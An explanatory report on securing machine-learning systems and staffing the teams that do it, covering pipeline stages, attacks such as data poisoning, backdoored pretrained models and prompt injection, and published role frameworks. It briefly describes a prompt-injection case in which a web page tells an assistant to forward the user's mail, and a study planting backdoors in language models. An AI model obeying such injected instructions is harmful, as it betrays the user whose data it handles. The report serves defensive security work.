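# Staffing a team to secure machine-learning systems: the roles and what each one does

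## How machine-learning systems are built and attacked

A machine-learning (ML) system is software whose behaviour comes partly from a model that developers have fitted to data. The term covers the model and the data pipelines and servers around it. Banks use ML systems to detect fraudulent payments, hospitals to help read medical images, and mail providers to filter spam. Securing one means keeping attackers from corrupting it, misleading it or taking data out of it. That work requires people who build models, people who study attackers, and experts in the law and in the field where the system operates.

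An ML system gets many of its rules from training, rather than from programmers as ordinary software does. A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how much each feature of an input counts towards the output. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Anyone who can change those examples can therefore change what the software does without touching its code. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* says the training data is as important as the model's source code.

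### The nine stages

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, an August 2025 guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides building and running an ML system into nine stages. A mail provider that wants a new spam filter would go through them roughly as follows.

In *planning and design*, the team decides what the filter must do, sketches the architecture and writes a threat model, which describes who might attack the filter, how, and what they would gain. In *data engineering*, engineers collect old messages, remove errors and duplicates, attach labels ("spam" or "not spam") and record where each batch came from. In *experimentation*, data scientists try different algorithms, adjust settings and compare results, often starting from a pretrained model that someone else has published. In *pipeline development and testing*, the team turns a successful experiment into an automated,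 repeatable workflow with quality checks.

Automation then handles much of the routine work. *Continuous integration* automatically tests every change to the code, data scripts or model before merging it. *Continuous deployment* packages the tested model and puts it into production. *Continuous training* repeats the earlier stages as new mail comes in, gathering new examples and then retraining, checking and releasing the model. In *serving*, the model answers one request for each incoming message. In *monitoring*, engineers watch for falling accuracy and for drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. If they find either, they retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

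The stages do not run strictly in numbered order. Retraining is listed seventh but follows monitoring in practice, integration tests run throughout, and OpenSSF notes that many of the stages run in parallel. Other sources divide the same work into fewer stages. *Landseer* (2026), a research paper on defences for ML models, uses four (data processing, training, testing, deployment), and the Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) uses a different four (design, model development, operations, continuous feedback). The finer division is useful mainly because it separates out automated retraining, where outside data can flow back into the model without anyone checking it.

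### The attacks

In *Introducing MLSecOps*, Eugene Neelou (2022), a security engineer who specialises in ML, sorts the common attacks on models into infection, manipulation and exfiltration. Infection includes poisoned data and trojan models, manipulation means tricking a model into making wrong decisions, and exfiltration means stealing algorithms or private data.

**Data poisoning** means changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. It mainly belongs to the data-engineering stage. An attacker who slips forged messages into the spam filter's training set can teach it to pass malicious mail as safe. Google distinguishes direct poisoning, where someone alters the dataset (such as an employee who mislabels images), from indirect poisoning, where someone contaminates a public source such as a website before the developers collect it. Poisoning can be very hard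 to detect. In one of OpenSSF's scenarios, an insider edits a configuration file so that training draws 70 per cent of its examples from a less trustworthy source instead of 50. Standard validation may miss the change because every example is genuine and has passed its checks. Poisoned test data lets a bad model pass its tests.

**Model skewing** exploits the many systems that retrain on user feedback. An attacker who behaves in a chosen way for long enough can shift what the model learns. For example, a spammer might open thousands of accounts and mark the same sort of message "not spam" from each. Skewing fits most naturally into continuous training, where it differs little from poisoning because both put misleading examples into the next round. In OpenSSF's examples, skewing is mostly distinguished by its slow pace, which may never trigger drift alarms.

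A **supply-chain attack** reaches a system through a library, dataset or pretrained model that its developers got from someone else. It can happen at almost any stage. During experimentation, a data scientist may install a charting package that also steals the training data. During continuous integration, a build server may fetch a malicious public package because its name resembles that of an internal one. A pretrained model may carry a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that only the attacker knows, and the backdoor can survive when a team adapts the model to its own task. Robust Intelligence's *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023) points out that developers still save most popular models in formats, such as Python's pickle, that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file.

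The remaining attacks mostly target serving, the stage at which the public can use the model. An **evasion attack** is an input designed to make a deployed model give a wrong answer, for example a malicious file that a malware detector classes as harmless. Criminals have made money this way. Robust Intelligence describes two people in China who got past live facial recognition in 2018, entered a municipal tax system and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A New Jersey man fooled the face-matching software of the identity service ID.me and filed $900,000 in false unemployment claims.

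**Prompt injection** hides instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts on them. An assistant summarising a web page may follow an instruction on the page to forward the user's mail, because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words. The Cloud Security Alliance groups prompt injection with evasion under "adversarial attacks", which seems fair because both target a model in use. But the damage can go well beyond a wrong answer when the model can send messages or run programs.

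Attackers can also **recover training data** from a finished model. In model inversion, they query the model repeatedly and reconstruct sensitive details from its outputs. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the model was trained on the patients of one clinic, this can reveal that the person was a patient there. In **model theft**, attackers copy the model file from a badly protected server or send enough queries to build a replica from the answers. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks, cites the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model with the help of unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models.

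Some of the incidents in that survey involved no trick against a model. ML systems are software running on servers, and the older ways of breaking into servers still work on them. A single misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, exposed credentials and opened its code repositories to outsiders. In the case known as ShadowRay, weak authentication let attackers seize computing resources.

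The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit body known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for machine learning in 2023. OpenSSF assigns its entries to the nine stages like this:

| Stage | Threats from the OWASP list |
|---|---|
| 1. Planning and design | All ten |
| 2. Data engineering | Data poisoning; supply-chain attack; model skewing |
| 3. Experimentation | Supply-chain attack; transfer-learning attack; model poisoning |
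| 4. Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning; supply-chain attack; model poisoning |
| 5. Continuous integration | Supply-chain attack |
| 6. Continuous deployment | Supply-chain attack; model poisoning |
| 7. Continuous training | Data poisoning; supply-chain attack; model skewing; model poisoning |
| 8. Serving | Input manipulation; model inversion; membership inference; model theft; supply-chain attack; output integrity attack |
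| 9. Monitoring | Input manipulation; data poisoning; model skewing; output integrity attack |

Input manipulation is OWASP's term for evasion. Model poisoning alters the weights or the training code, while data poisoning alters the training examples. A transfer-learning attack uses a backdoored pretrained model, as described above. An output integrity attack changes the model's answers after it produces them, or floods the service until it fails. Prompt injection is not on this list because OWASP keeps a separate one for large language models.

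The table lists all ten threats under planning because a control left out of the design will be missing later. It includes monitoring because attackers can target it by sending odd but harmless inputs until staff tire of false alarms and stop responding. The table records expert judgement about where each threat is most likely, not a count of incidents, and the boundaries between its categories are somewhat arbitrary. For example, it lists model theft only under planning and serving, but in OpenSSF's own scenario for experimentation, a malicious package steals intellectual property, which OpenSSF classifies as a supply-chain threat.

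### From DevOps to MLSecOps

The ways of organising this work go by five overlapping names. DevOps came first, and the other four adapt it to security, machine learning or both.

*DevOps* joins software development to operations, the running of software once it is live. These used to be separate departments with conflicting interests, since developers wanted frequent releases and operators wanted stability. DevOps gives them shared goals and automates the path from a code change to a running release. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Patrick Debois, a Belgian consultant, at a 2008 conference. *ML Operations*, a textbook chapter, dates the word to 2009, when Debois organised the first DevOpsDays in Ghent. Debois recalled in *InfoQ Interview 2012* that the name came about because "Agile System Administration Days" was too long for a Twitter hashtag.

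As software releases got faster, security fell behind because security teams still did their checks at the end. *DevSecOps* builds security into every step of writing, releasing and running software. For example, automatic tools scan the code and its third-party components at each change, and developers learn to write secure code. Chris Boorman, a marketing executive at the software company CA Technologies, credits the concept to the Gartner analysts Neil MacDonald and Cameron Haight in 2012, and quotes MacDonald from that year on the need for DevOps to balance speed with protection. Tischart (2016), in *DevOpsSec, SecDevOps, DevSecOps*, was still asking which of the three names to use. Zhao, Clear and Lal (2024), in *Identifying the primary dimensions of DevSecOps*, treat the names as synonyms. They most often found DevSecOps defined as collaboration among development, operations and security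 teams to bring security practices into DevOps.

*MLOps* is the set of practices for building, releasing, monitoring and retraining machine-learning models in production. It applies DevOps to machine learning and adds tasks that ordinary software does not have, such as tracking data versions, reproducing experiments and retraining models when their performance decays. Sources disagree about when the term originated. The Cloud Security Alliance says it was coined in 2015, and *Towards Secure MLOps* also traces MLOps to that year, starting with a paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google on the hidden costs of maintaining ML systems. The textbook *ML Operations* says that paper identified the problems and the term followed around 2018. The textbook's account is probably better because it distinguishes the problems from the name.

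*MLSecOps* builds security into every step of MLOps. It is uncertain who first used the word. Neelou claims to have coined it in 2017, and a colleague of his repeats the claim in a post for Robust Intelligence, but neither cites a document from that year. The word had appeared in print by 22 May 2020, in *Are you ready for MLSecOps?* (2020), a blog post by the IT services company NTT DATA that named evasion, poisoning and the swapping of one model for another. In a scholarly paper the next year, *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) proposed a form of MLSecOps modeled on DevSecOps and split the work among teams that build, attack and defend models.

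MLSecOps is also called *SecMLOps*. Xinrui Zhang and Jason Jaskolka of Carleton University in Canada presented SecMLOps at a software-quality conference in December 2022 (Carleton University, *New Publication Conceptualizing the Secure Machine Learning Operations (SecMLOps) Paradigm*). *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) reviewed the literature and found no broadly accepted definition under either name. Practitioners seemed to prefer "MLSecOps" and academics "SecMLOps". But only 13 sources met the review's criteria, and 12 were technical articles from outside the academic literature, so the finding about academics rests on a single paper, Zhang and Jaskolka's. The field was young in 2024, and much of its advice came from vendors.

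### Knowledge spread over several professions

Dealing with the insider who changed the sampling ratio from 50 to 70 per cent requires knowledge from several roles. To prevent the change, a security engineer would restrict and log edits to the configuration file, but has no reason to single out that file unless a data engineer explains what it controls. A data scientist might notice accuracy slipping, but could put it down to drift or another innocent cause. A spam specialist is more likely to see that the new mistakes all favour one kind of sender. Restoring the file takes a minute, but the models trained in the meantime keep the fault. Somebody has to identify those models, which is possible only if the team recorded the provenance of each one, and then retrain and retest them. As Kalin and colleagues put it, a security patch in machine learning may look a lot like a new model. If the incident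 also exposed personal data, a lawyer has to say whom the company must tell.

Few people have all of this knowledge. OpenSSF, citing a 2024 survey on security education, reports that data scientists and ML engineers know much less about security on average than traditional software developers do. Meanwhile, security staff have to protect AI systems, and Google wrote its primer partly because people outside AI development do not yet widely understand how these systems work. Training can help both groups, but even Robust Intelligence, which recommends teaching security practices to data scientists, does not expect them to become security experts. A team therefore still needs several people with different expertise who talk to one another.

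## How the work differs from a DevSecOps team's

A DevSecOps team, which secures ordinary software, consists of developers, operations engineers and security engineers. Developers write the code and fix its faults. Operations engineers run the servers, the cloud accounts and the automated pipeline that carries each change into production. Security engineers choose the pipeline's checks, review designs and help developers interpret the results. OpenSSF describes a typical product security engineer as someone who sits with the development teams, knows the scanning tools well and writes little code.

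Every change to the code goes through much the same routine. Static analysis checks the program for dangerous patterns without running it. Dynamic analysis probes the running program from outside, and fuzzing feeds it malformed input to see whether it crashes. A dependency check compares third-party libraries with public lists of known vulnerabilities, most of which have CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. A release gate stops any version that fails. Once the software is live, operations engineers install patches and watch the logs for intruders.

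ML systems need all of this too. OpenSSF treats MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, which should already be mature. It lists six challenges for teams that add this layer, beginning with "Distinct Threats for DevSecOps vs MLSecOps". DevSecOps deals with injection flaws, insecure settings and vulnerable code. ML systems also face poisoned data, evasion, model theft and the recovery of training data, which do not fit neatly into those categories and need their own controls. The other five are the complexity of continuous training, the opacity of models, the risks of frequent retraining, the difficulty of tracing and reproducing a model, and the difficulty of assessing risk.

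### Duty by duty

| Duty | Ordinary software | ML system | Who gains or loses work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to protect | Code, settings, credentials, customer records | The same, plus training data, labels and model weights | Data engineers gain |
| Recognising a flaw | A faulty line of code or setting | Also harmful behaviour from a model whose code is correct | Data scientists and domain experts gain |
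| Testing | Scanners, fuzzing, penetration tests | The same, plus attacks on the model, scored as success rates | Red teamers and data scientists gain |
| Running the release gate | Known flaws are absent and a known exploit fails | Also, the model scores above a threshold on chosen data | ML engineers gain; security engineers lose sole control |
| Repair | Change the code and install the new version | Clean the data, retrain and retest, or restrict what the model can do | Data engineers and data scientists gain; developers lose the lead on model faults |
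| Monitoring | Intrusions, errors, outages | The same, plus drift, odd queries and shifts in the answers | ML engineers gain |
| Judging how serious it is | Security engineer and developer | Also data scientist, domain expert and sometimes lawyer | Security engineers lose the power to decide alone |

An ML team has to protect everything a DevSecOps team does, such as customer records that could be stolen, and also has to guard training data against unauthorized changes. Permission to edit a dataset therefore needs as much control as permission to edit code. Most of the extra work falls to data engineers, who according to OpenSSF often lack built-in tools for detecting tampering or tracing where a dataset came from. Operations engineers have the smaller added job of guarding model files and training servers.

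Flaws are harder to recognise in machine-learning systems. A security engineer can usually point to the line of code that contains a flaw in ordinary software, but a poisoned model may run on faultless code. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) proposes counting an attack as successful if it makes the system violate its behavioural objectives, as well as if it gains control of a resource. It also warns that a successful attack on a model in isolation does not always penetrate the larger system. For example, a data scientist can show that altering a few pixels changes a scan's classification, but whether that matters depends on what the hospital does with the result. The team needs a domain expert, someone who knows the field where the system is used, to judge that.

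Security engineers also get less help from public records. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 320 of them mentioned a CVE number. These figures overstate the gap somewhat, because about 13 per cent of the posts they checked by hand did not concern security, and many discussions about ordinary software also lack a CVE number. Still, a team that waits for a CVE entry will miss most of what developers are reporting.

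Testing the code changes less than testing the model. OpenSSF says a static scanner may catch a risky command or file permission but will not warn that an evaluation script is inadequate. Typical rule sets may also miss an unsafe way of saving a model. Data scientists and red teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do) have to test for what the scanners miss by attacking the model itself. Their results are rates. OpenSSF says that many ML threats have only probabilistic defences, which do badly against an attacker who can keep trying. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

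This limits what a release gate can prove. A gate for ordinary software can show that a particular exploit no longer works and that the file is the one the build server signed, though it cannot rule out unknown flaws. For a model, the main evidence is a test score. If a spam filter blocks all 3,000 malicious messages in a test, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than about 0.1 per cent of malicious messages from the same source, but an attacker will look for a different kind of message. The team also cannot find a backdoor by reading the model because, as OpenSSF notes, current explanation tools are poor at revealing them. OpenSSF suggests running the evaluation in a sealed part of the processor that produces a tamper-proof record of the model, the dataset and the score. This stops staff from misreporting a score, though a backdoored model can still score well. ML engineers,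 who put models into production, take on running these evaluations, and somebody has to choose the passing score.

The two kinds of work differ most in how faults are repaired. A developer who corrects a line of code knows what the new line does, but retraining a model can introduce new faults, and OpenSSF warns that the same pipeline is unlikely to produce the same model twice. Each round of retraining can also let in more manipulated data, often too fast for manual review. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 posts closely and found fewer solutions per issue for models (33 for 164 issues) and data (6 for 77) than for software and systems (369 for 945). Developers tended to work around a model's faults, for example by rewording prompts, rather than change the model.

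Prompt injection may never be completely fixed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models inherently mix instructions with other text. The paper recommends designing the system so that a successful injection can do little damage. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. This returns much of the work to developers and security engineers, who know how to restrict what a program may do.

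Monitoring an ML system means watching its answers as well as its servers. OpenSSF recommends tracking model performance, usage and request details, and says drift monitoring may help detect malicious input. For systems built on language models, David C adds failed tool calls to the list, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. ML engineers take on this monitoring, and security staff who receive the alerts may need their help to tell an attack from drift or a broken data feed.

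Judging how serious a flaw is takes knowledge from more people than it does in a DevSecOps team. A security engineer can rate most flaws in ordinary code from experience with similar ones. OpenSSF finds risk assessment harder for AI because the measures conflict, as when a more secure model is harder to explain, and because the damage depends on context. Few security engineers can say, for example, how many missed tumours would justify withdrawing a diagnostic model.

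### Two flaws from discovery to repair

Suppose a mail provider lets customers search their old messages, and its program builds the database query by pasting the customer's words into a line of SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. This creates a bug called SQL injection, where someone can type a quotation mark followed by a fragment of SQL and make the database run the fragment and return other people's mail.

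A static scanner flags the line. A security engineer tries the attack on a test copy, confirms that it works and rates the bug as severe. An operations engineer switches off the search box and checks the logs for signs that anyone has exploited the bug. A developer then rewrites the code with a parameterised query, which sends the customer's words separately from the command. As David C explains, the database can then never interpret those words as an instruction. The developer adds the attack to the automatic tests, a colleague reviews the change, and the operations engineer releases it. The security engineer repeats the attack, confirms that it fails and closes the case. If the logs show that mail was stolen, lawyers also have work to do, but the team can repair the bug without them.

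The same provider retrains its spam filter every week on messages that customers have marked. A fraudster opens several hundred accounts, sends them fake invoices with an unusual footer, and marks each one "not spam". The filter learns to treat the footer as a sign of legitimate mail. If 50 of the 100,000 messages in the provider's test set are such invoices, letting all 50 through lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, and the model passes the release gate.

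The first sign of trouble is customers complaining about fake invoices, not an alarm from a scanner. A spam analyst, the domain expert here, notices that the invoices share a footer. A data scientist adds the footer to other spam and finds that the filter now passes it. The filter has learned to treat the footer as a sign of legitimate mail, but it might have learned this from a real supplier that used the same footer. A data engineer traces the labels it learned from to the accounts that supplied them. A security engineer then establishes that this was an attack by finding that most of those accounts were opened within the same two days.

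An ML engineer now restores a model trained before the first false label, using the data engineer's provenance records to choose it. This model has not seen recent spam and will miss some, so the analyst and the product's manager decide whether that is tolerable. The security engineer suspends the fraudster's known accounts, and the data engineer removes their labels. The fraudster may have other accounts, so the analyst rereads a sample of the remaining labelled messages, perhaps after a privacy lawyer has confirmed that staff may read customers' mail for this purpose. The data scientist retrains the filter and tests it on ordinary messages and on messages with the footer. The ML engineer looks for other models that used the same labels. A developer changes the feedback system so that labels from new accounts count for less.

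The SQL bug required people from three professions, and the poisoned data required people from at least six. A security engineer can recognise an SQL injection bug in any company's code because the fault lies in how the program handles text. A false "not spam" label is a well-formed record, so only somebody who knows the mail can tell that it is false. The parameterised query removes the cause of the bug, but the retrained filter has only passed some tests, and somebody has to decide whether those tests are enough.

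### The case for conventional security staff

Even with these differences, there is a case for hiring ordinary security engineers first. OpenSSF's plan of the work assigns a product security engineer to all nine stages and says that teams should develop ML pipelines like any other software. Many of its controls, such as isolating the build server and scanning dependencies, would be familiar to a DevSecOps team. Some attacks on models also have conventional fixes. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the ML library TensorFlow that used manipulated images to deceive a model. The proposed fix was for the software to check its inputs properly.

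*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) observed that people who attack ML systems have methods other than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Many published attacks find the most effective alteration by using a gradient, which shows how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against the published attacks.

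To test this, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing-website detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a closer look at a small subset of the rest revealed evasion techniques known for decades. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

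This was good evidence that simple attacks work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones do not happen, because a page that had fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain samples. They ended their presentation by conceding, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The claim has had little independent testing since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues as its authority. The incident database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it collects alleged harms and near-harms, and a report of a harm may not show how an attacker chose an input.

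Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the fullest recent case for relying on conventional measures. A robust model, one that is hard to fool, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. They compare the costs with a simple model. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the normal model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. The error rates are then:

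- normal model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
- robust model: 1 − A + z

A robust model and an ordinary one perform equally well when z = Ap, where z is the robust model's accuracy, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are not attacks. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having, even before counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should restrict access, audit predictions and secure the surrounding system first.

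The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, which is conceivable for a bank, the break-even accuracy in the same example falls to about 47 per cent. They make an exception for products that attackers can take apart at leisure, where they consider robust methods one of the few workable defences. For example, the antivirus product Cylance contained a list of trusted programs that could be extracted from the software, and adding text from that list to malicious files made the detector pass them.

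Their dismissal of poisoning is less convincing. They rate it as unrealistic or impractical for the average company, and they found no real case in which the attacker lacked full knowledge of the model. But they excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, including one they themselves describe as poisoning, in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. If real attackers prefer simple methods, this leaves out the most important cases. Their other objection is that poisoning would probably take more effort than it is worth if an attacker had to alter a lot of data. But *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) cites a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, whatever its size. For a model with 13 billion weights, that was about 0.00016 per cent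 of the training text. The study was an experiment and did not measure how often criminals do this.

### Incident data from 2025 and 2026

The best recent figures on breaches mostly support the conventional view. IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations that had data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20 per cent reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, compared with 13 per cent in the previous year's report (IBM, 2025). The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27 per cent each. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, which covers the 2025 report, also lists supply-chain compromises as the most common cause.

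Access control looks like the most obvious failing. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40 per cent of all the organisations had such controls on their models and data, so lacking them was common, though apparently more common among those breached. In a passage quoted in Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the report blames basic gaps "that don't even require attacker sophistication". Operations and security engineers can close most of these gaps.

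Other evidence supports this. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects applications to language models. Attackers exploited it within 36 hours and targeted databases that held keys to the model providers' services. According to *Inference-Layer Security*, the company Pillar Security counted about 972 attack sessions a day for 40 days on honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do. Among the posts that Nguyen and colleagues classified, 84 per cent of the issues concerned software, systems or outside tools. Without the many compatibility problems that only caused crashes, the figure is 80 per cent. However, these were developers' reports, and most did not describe an attack.

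The two leading causes in IBM's study, however, account for at most 54 per cent of the AI-related breaches. The costliest incidents involved model inversion, which averaged $6.07 million, and prompt injection, which averaged $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Breach surveys also count only what the victims noticed. A stolen database may turn up for sale, but a poisoned model can keep working almost normally for months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) concludes that attacks specific to AI are still rare but could do enough damage to justify preparing for them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the six most-studied kinds of attack could all apply to systems in use, although researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they usually get.

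Attackers combine conventional methods with attacks on the model itself. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot that imitated an unprotected language-model server. Intruders tricked the server into fetching cloud credentials from internal addresses, an ordinary web attack, and also tried to extract credentials from the model through prompt injection. The experiment shows that some intruders who get in through an ordinary weakness also know ways to attack a model. It cannot show how common open servers are, because its designers left this one open on purpose.

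Conventional security staff should therefore come first where servers are open and credentials badly kept, which is very common according to IBM's figures. They still cannot deal with poisoning on their own, even with the remedies that Raff and colleagues prefer. A security engineer can set up one of these, which adds a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label so that any later change is detectable. But the fraudster with several hundred mail accounts supplied false labels from the start, and signing them would only preserve them. For that problem, Raff and colleagues recommend using several labellers and checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand, which takes people who can tell a fake invoice from a real one.

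## The roles that published frameworks name and omit

The spam analyst who recognised the fake invoices has no obvious place in the main published lists of roles for ML teams. Three of the four lists compared here also omit lawyers.

*Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, by Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2022), is the oldest of the frameworks. It sets out seven roles for building and running ML systems in general, without a focus on security. A business stakeholder sets the goal and reports on the return on investment. A solution architect designs the system and picks the technologies. A data scientist turns the business problem into one that a model can solve, and builds the model. A data engineer builds the pipelines that supply the model's data, a software engineer turns the result into a well-made product, and a DevOps engineer automates release and monitoring. An ML engineer combines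 some of the skills of each of the other technical roles.

Zhang and colleagues keep these seven and add a SecMLOps engineer, who looks after security from planning to operation. OpenSSF presents its roles as personas, invented people with a first name and a short biography, such as "Pang the Product Security Engineer". OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Center of Excellence Guide* names groups of staff instead of jobs. The guide is for companies setting up a centre of excellence, a body in which several departments agree on how to use generative AI safely.

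| Work | Kreuzberger and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | OpenSSF | OWASP guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Business stakeholder | Business stakeholder | Executives* | – |
| Designing the system | Solution architect | Solution architect | Solution architect | – |
| Building models | Data scientist | Data scientist | Data scientist | Data science |
| Supplying data | Data engineer | Data engineer | Data engineer | – |
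| Writing other software | Software engineer | Software engineer | Software developer | – |
| Testing software | – | – | Test engineer | – |
| Release and infrastructure | DevOps engineer | DevOps engineer | IT infrastructure engineer; cloud platform administrator* | Operations |
| Running models | ML engineer | MLOps engineer | AI/ML engineer | – |
| Security | – | SecMLOps engineer | Product security engineer; security governance lead* | Security |
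| Law and data policy | – | SecMLOps engineer | Data governance analyst* | Legal |
| Knowledge of the field of use | – | – | – | End-users, in part |

\* OpenSSF describes this role but does not assign it to any stage of the work.

The last row has the fewest entries, and OWASP's entry belongs there only when end-users know the field in which the model is used. Radiologists who use a diagnostic model know the medicine, but most customers who use a spam filter know little about fraud. OWASP's meaning is also unclear, because the guide's own description mentions "end-users", while the announcement by OWASP (2024) mentions "end-user engagement teams", who would be staff dealing with users.

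None of the lists includes a separate red teamer. Zhang and colleagues assign security testing to the SecMLOps engineer, who has many other duties. OpenSSF's test engineer writes automated tests and tracks how much of the code they cover, which takes different skills from thinking like an attacker.

Some frameworks outside security include the roles that the security lists omit. *AI Application Operations* (2026), on running AI in organisations, names a domain expert, a business analyst and a product manager, and notes that the MLOps literature often treats such roles as peripheral. Their omission from the security lists seems to come from MLOps.

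### What the lists rest on

Three of the four lists are closely related. Zhang and colleagues extend the seven roles of Kreuzberger and colleagues, and OpenSSF cites the same seven as the foundation for its personas. Their agreement that a team needs, for example, a data engineer and a solution architect is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

The original study was careful but small. Kreuzberger and colleagues searched for academic articles in May 2021, got 1,864 results, read 194 of them in detail and kept 27. They also examined 11 software tools. Between June and August 2021, they interviewed eight practitioners found through LinkedIn. The journal version, Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2023), uses the same articles and interviews.

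Support for the seven roles is uneven. The paper cites all eight interviewees for the data scientist and the data engineer, seven for the DevOps engineer, four for the business stakeholder, and only two each for the solution architect and the software engineer. Two interviewees out of eight is weak evidence for a role that Zhang and colleagues later put in charge of secure design.

The absence of lawyers, security engineers and radiologists from the study's list is also poor evidence about whether a secure system needs them, because the researchers weren't looking for those roles. Their question was "What is MLOps?", and their search terms combined machine learning with DevOps and automated release.

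Zhang and colleagues say they reviewed the literature on ML security, MLOps and DevSecOps, but they do not report how many works they read or how they chose them. OpenSSF describes its personas as rooted in real-world responsibilities and informed by its contact with open-source contributors, but it reports no survey or interviews. According to OWASP's announcement, cybersecurity professionals and chief information security officers wrote its guide. The guide's inclusion of lawyers is more interesting because security staff were naming a profession other than their own, but it is still expert opinion.

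The lists also address different kinds of systems. OpenSSF focuses on classic machine learning, and OWASP on generative AI. Zhang and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector. They also discuss extending their framework to language models, for example by filtering prompts and monitoring conversations for attacks, but they add no role for this work.

The published lists of roles lack detail even for ordinary MLOps. *ML Skill Profiles* (2024), a white paper from the German AI organisation appliedAI, reviews several, including that of Kreuzberger and colleagues, and finds them good overviews that give too little guidance on the right composition of a team.

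### OpenSSF's map of roles to stages

Unlike the other lists, OpenSSF's assigns personas to the nine stages of an ML system's life. The product security engineer appears at every stage. The table below shows the other personas at each stage.

| Stage | Roles beside the product security engineer |
|---|---|
| 1. Planning and design | Solution architect; ML engineer |
| 2. Data engineering | Data engineer |
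| 3. Experimentation | Data scientist |
| 4. Pipeline development and testing | Data scientist; software developer; test engineer |
| 5. Continuous integration | ML engineer; test engineer; IT infrastructure engineer |
| 6. Continuous deployment | ML engineer; IT infrastructure engineer |
| 7. Continuous training | ML engineer |
| 8. Serving | ML engineer |
| 9. Monitoring | ML engineer |

The map names the fewest roles for the stages after the system goes live. Continuous training, serving and monitoring each have only two, the product security engineer and the ML engineer. Yet OpenSSF lists data poisoning as a threat to both continuous training and monitoring, and dealing with the poisoned spam filter took at least six professions. The data engineer who traced the false labels appears on the map only at stage 2, and the data scientist who found the connection to the footer appears only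 at stages 3 and 4.

Continuous training, stage 7 of the map, automatically repeats the earlier stages so that the data engineer and data scientist don't have to redo the work by hand. Their roles in those earlier stages therefore don't ensure that they review the new data, and they may never look at it unless somebody gives them a duty at stage 7. OpenSSF itself says that several teams own the components involved in continuous training.

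The wider MLOps literature also puts more people at these stages. Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 peer-reviewed works and 48 others, such as company white papers, in *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues*. They write that IT operations teams typically lack the skills to monitor a model, so these teams have to work with data scientists. For the data pipeline used in retraining, they call for software engineers, operations staff, data engineers and data scientists.

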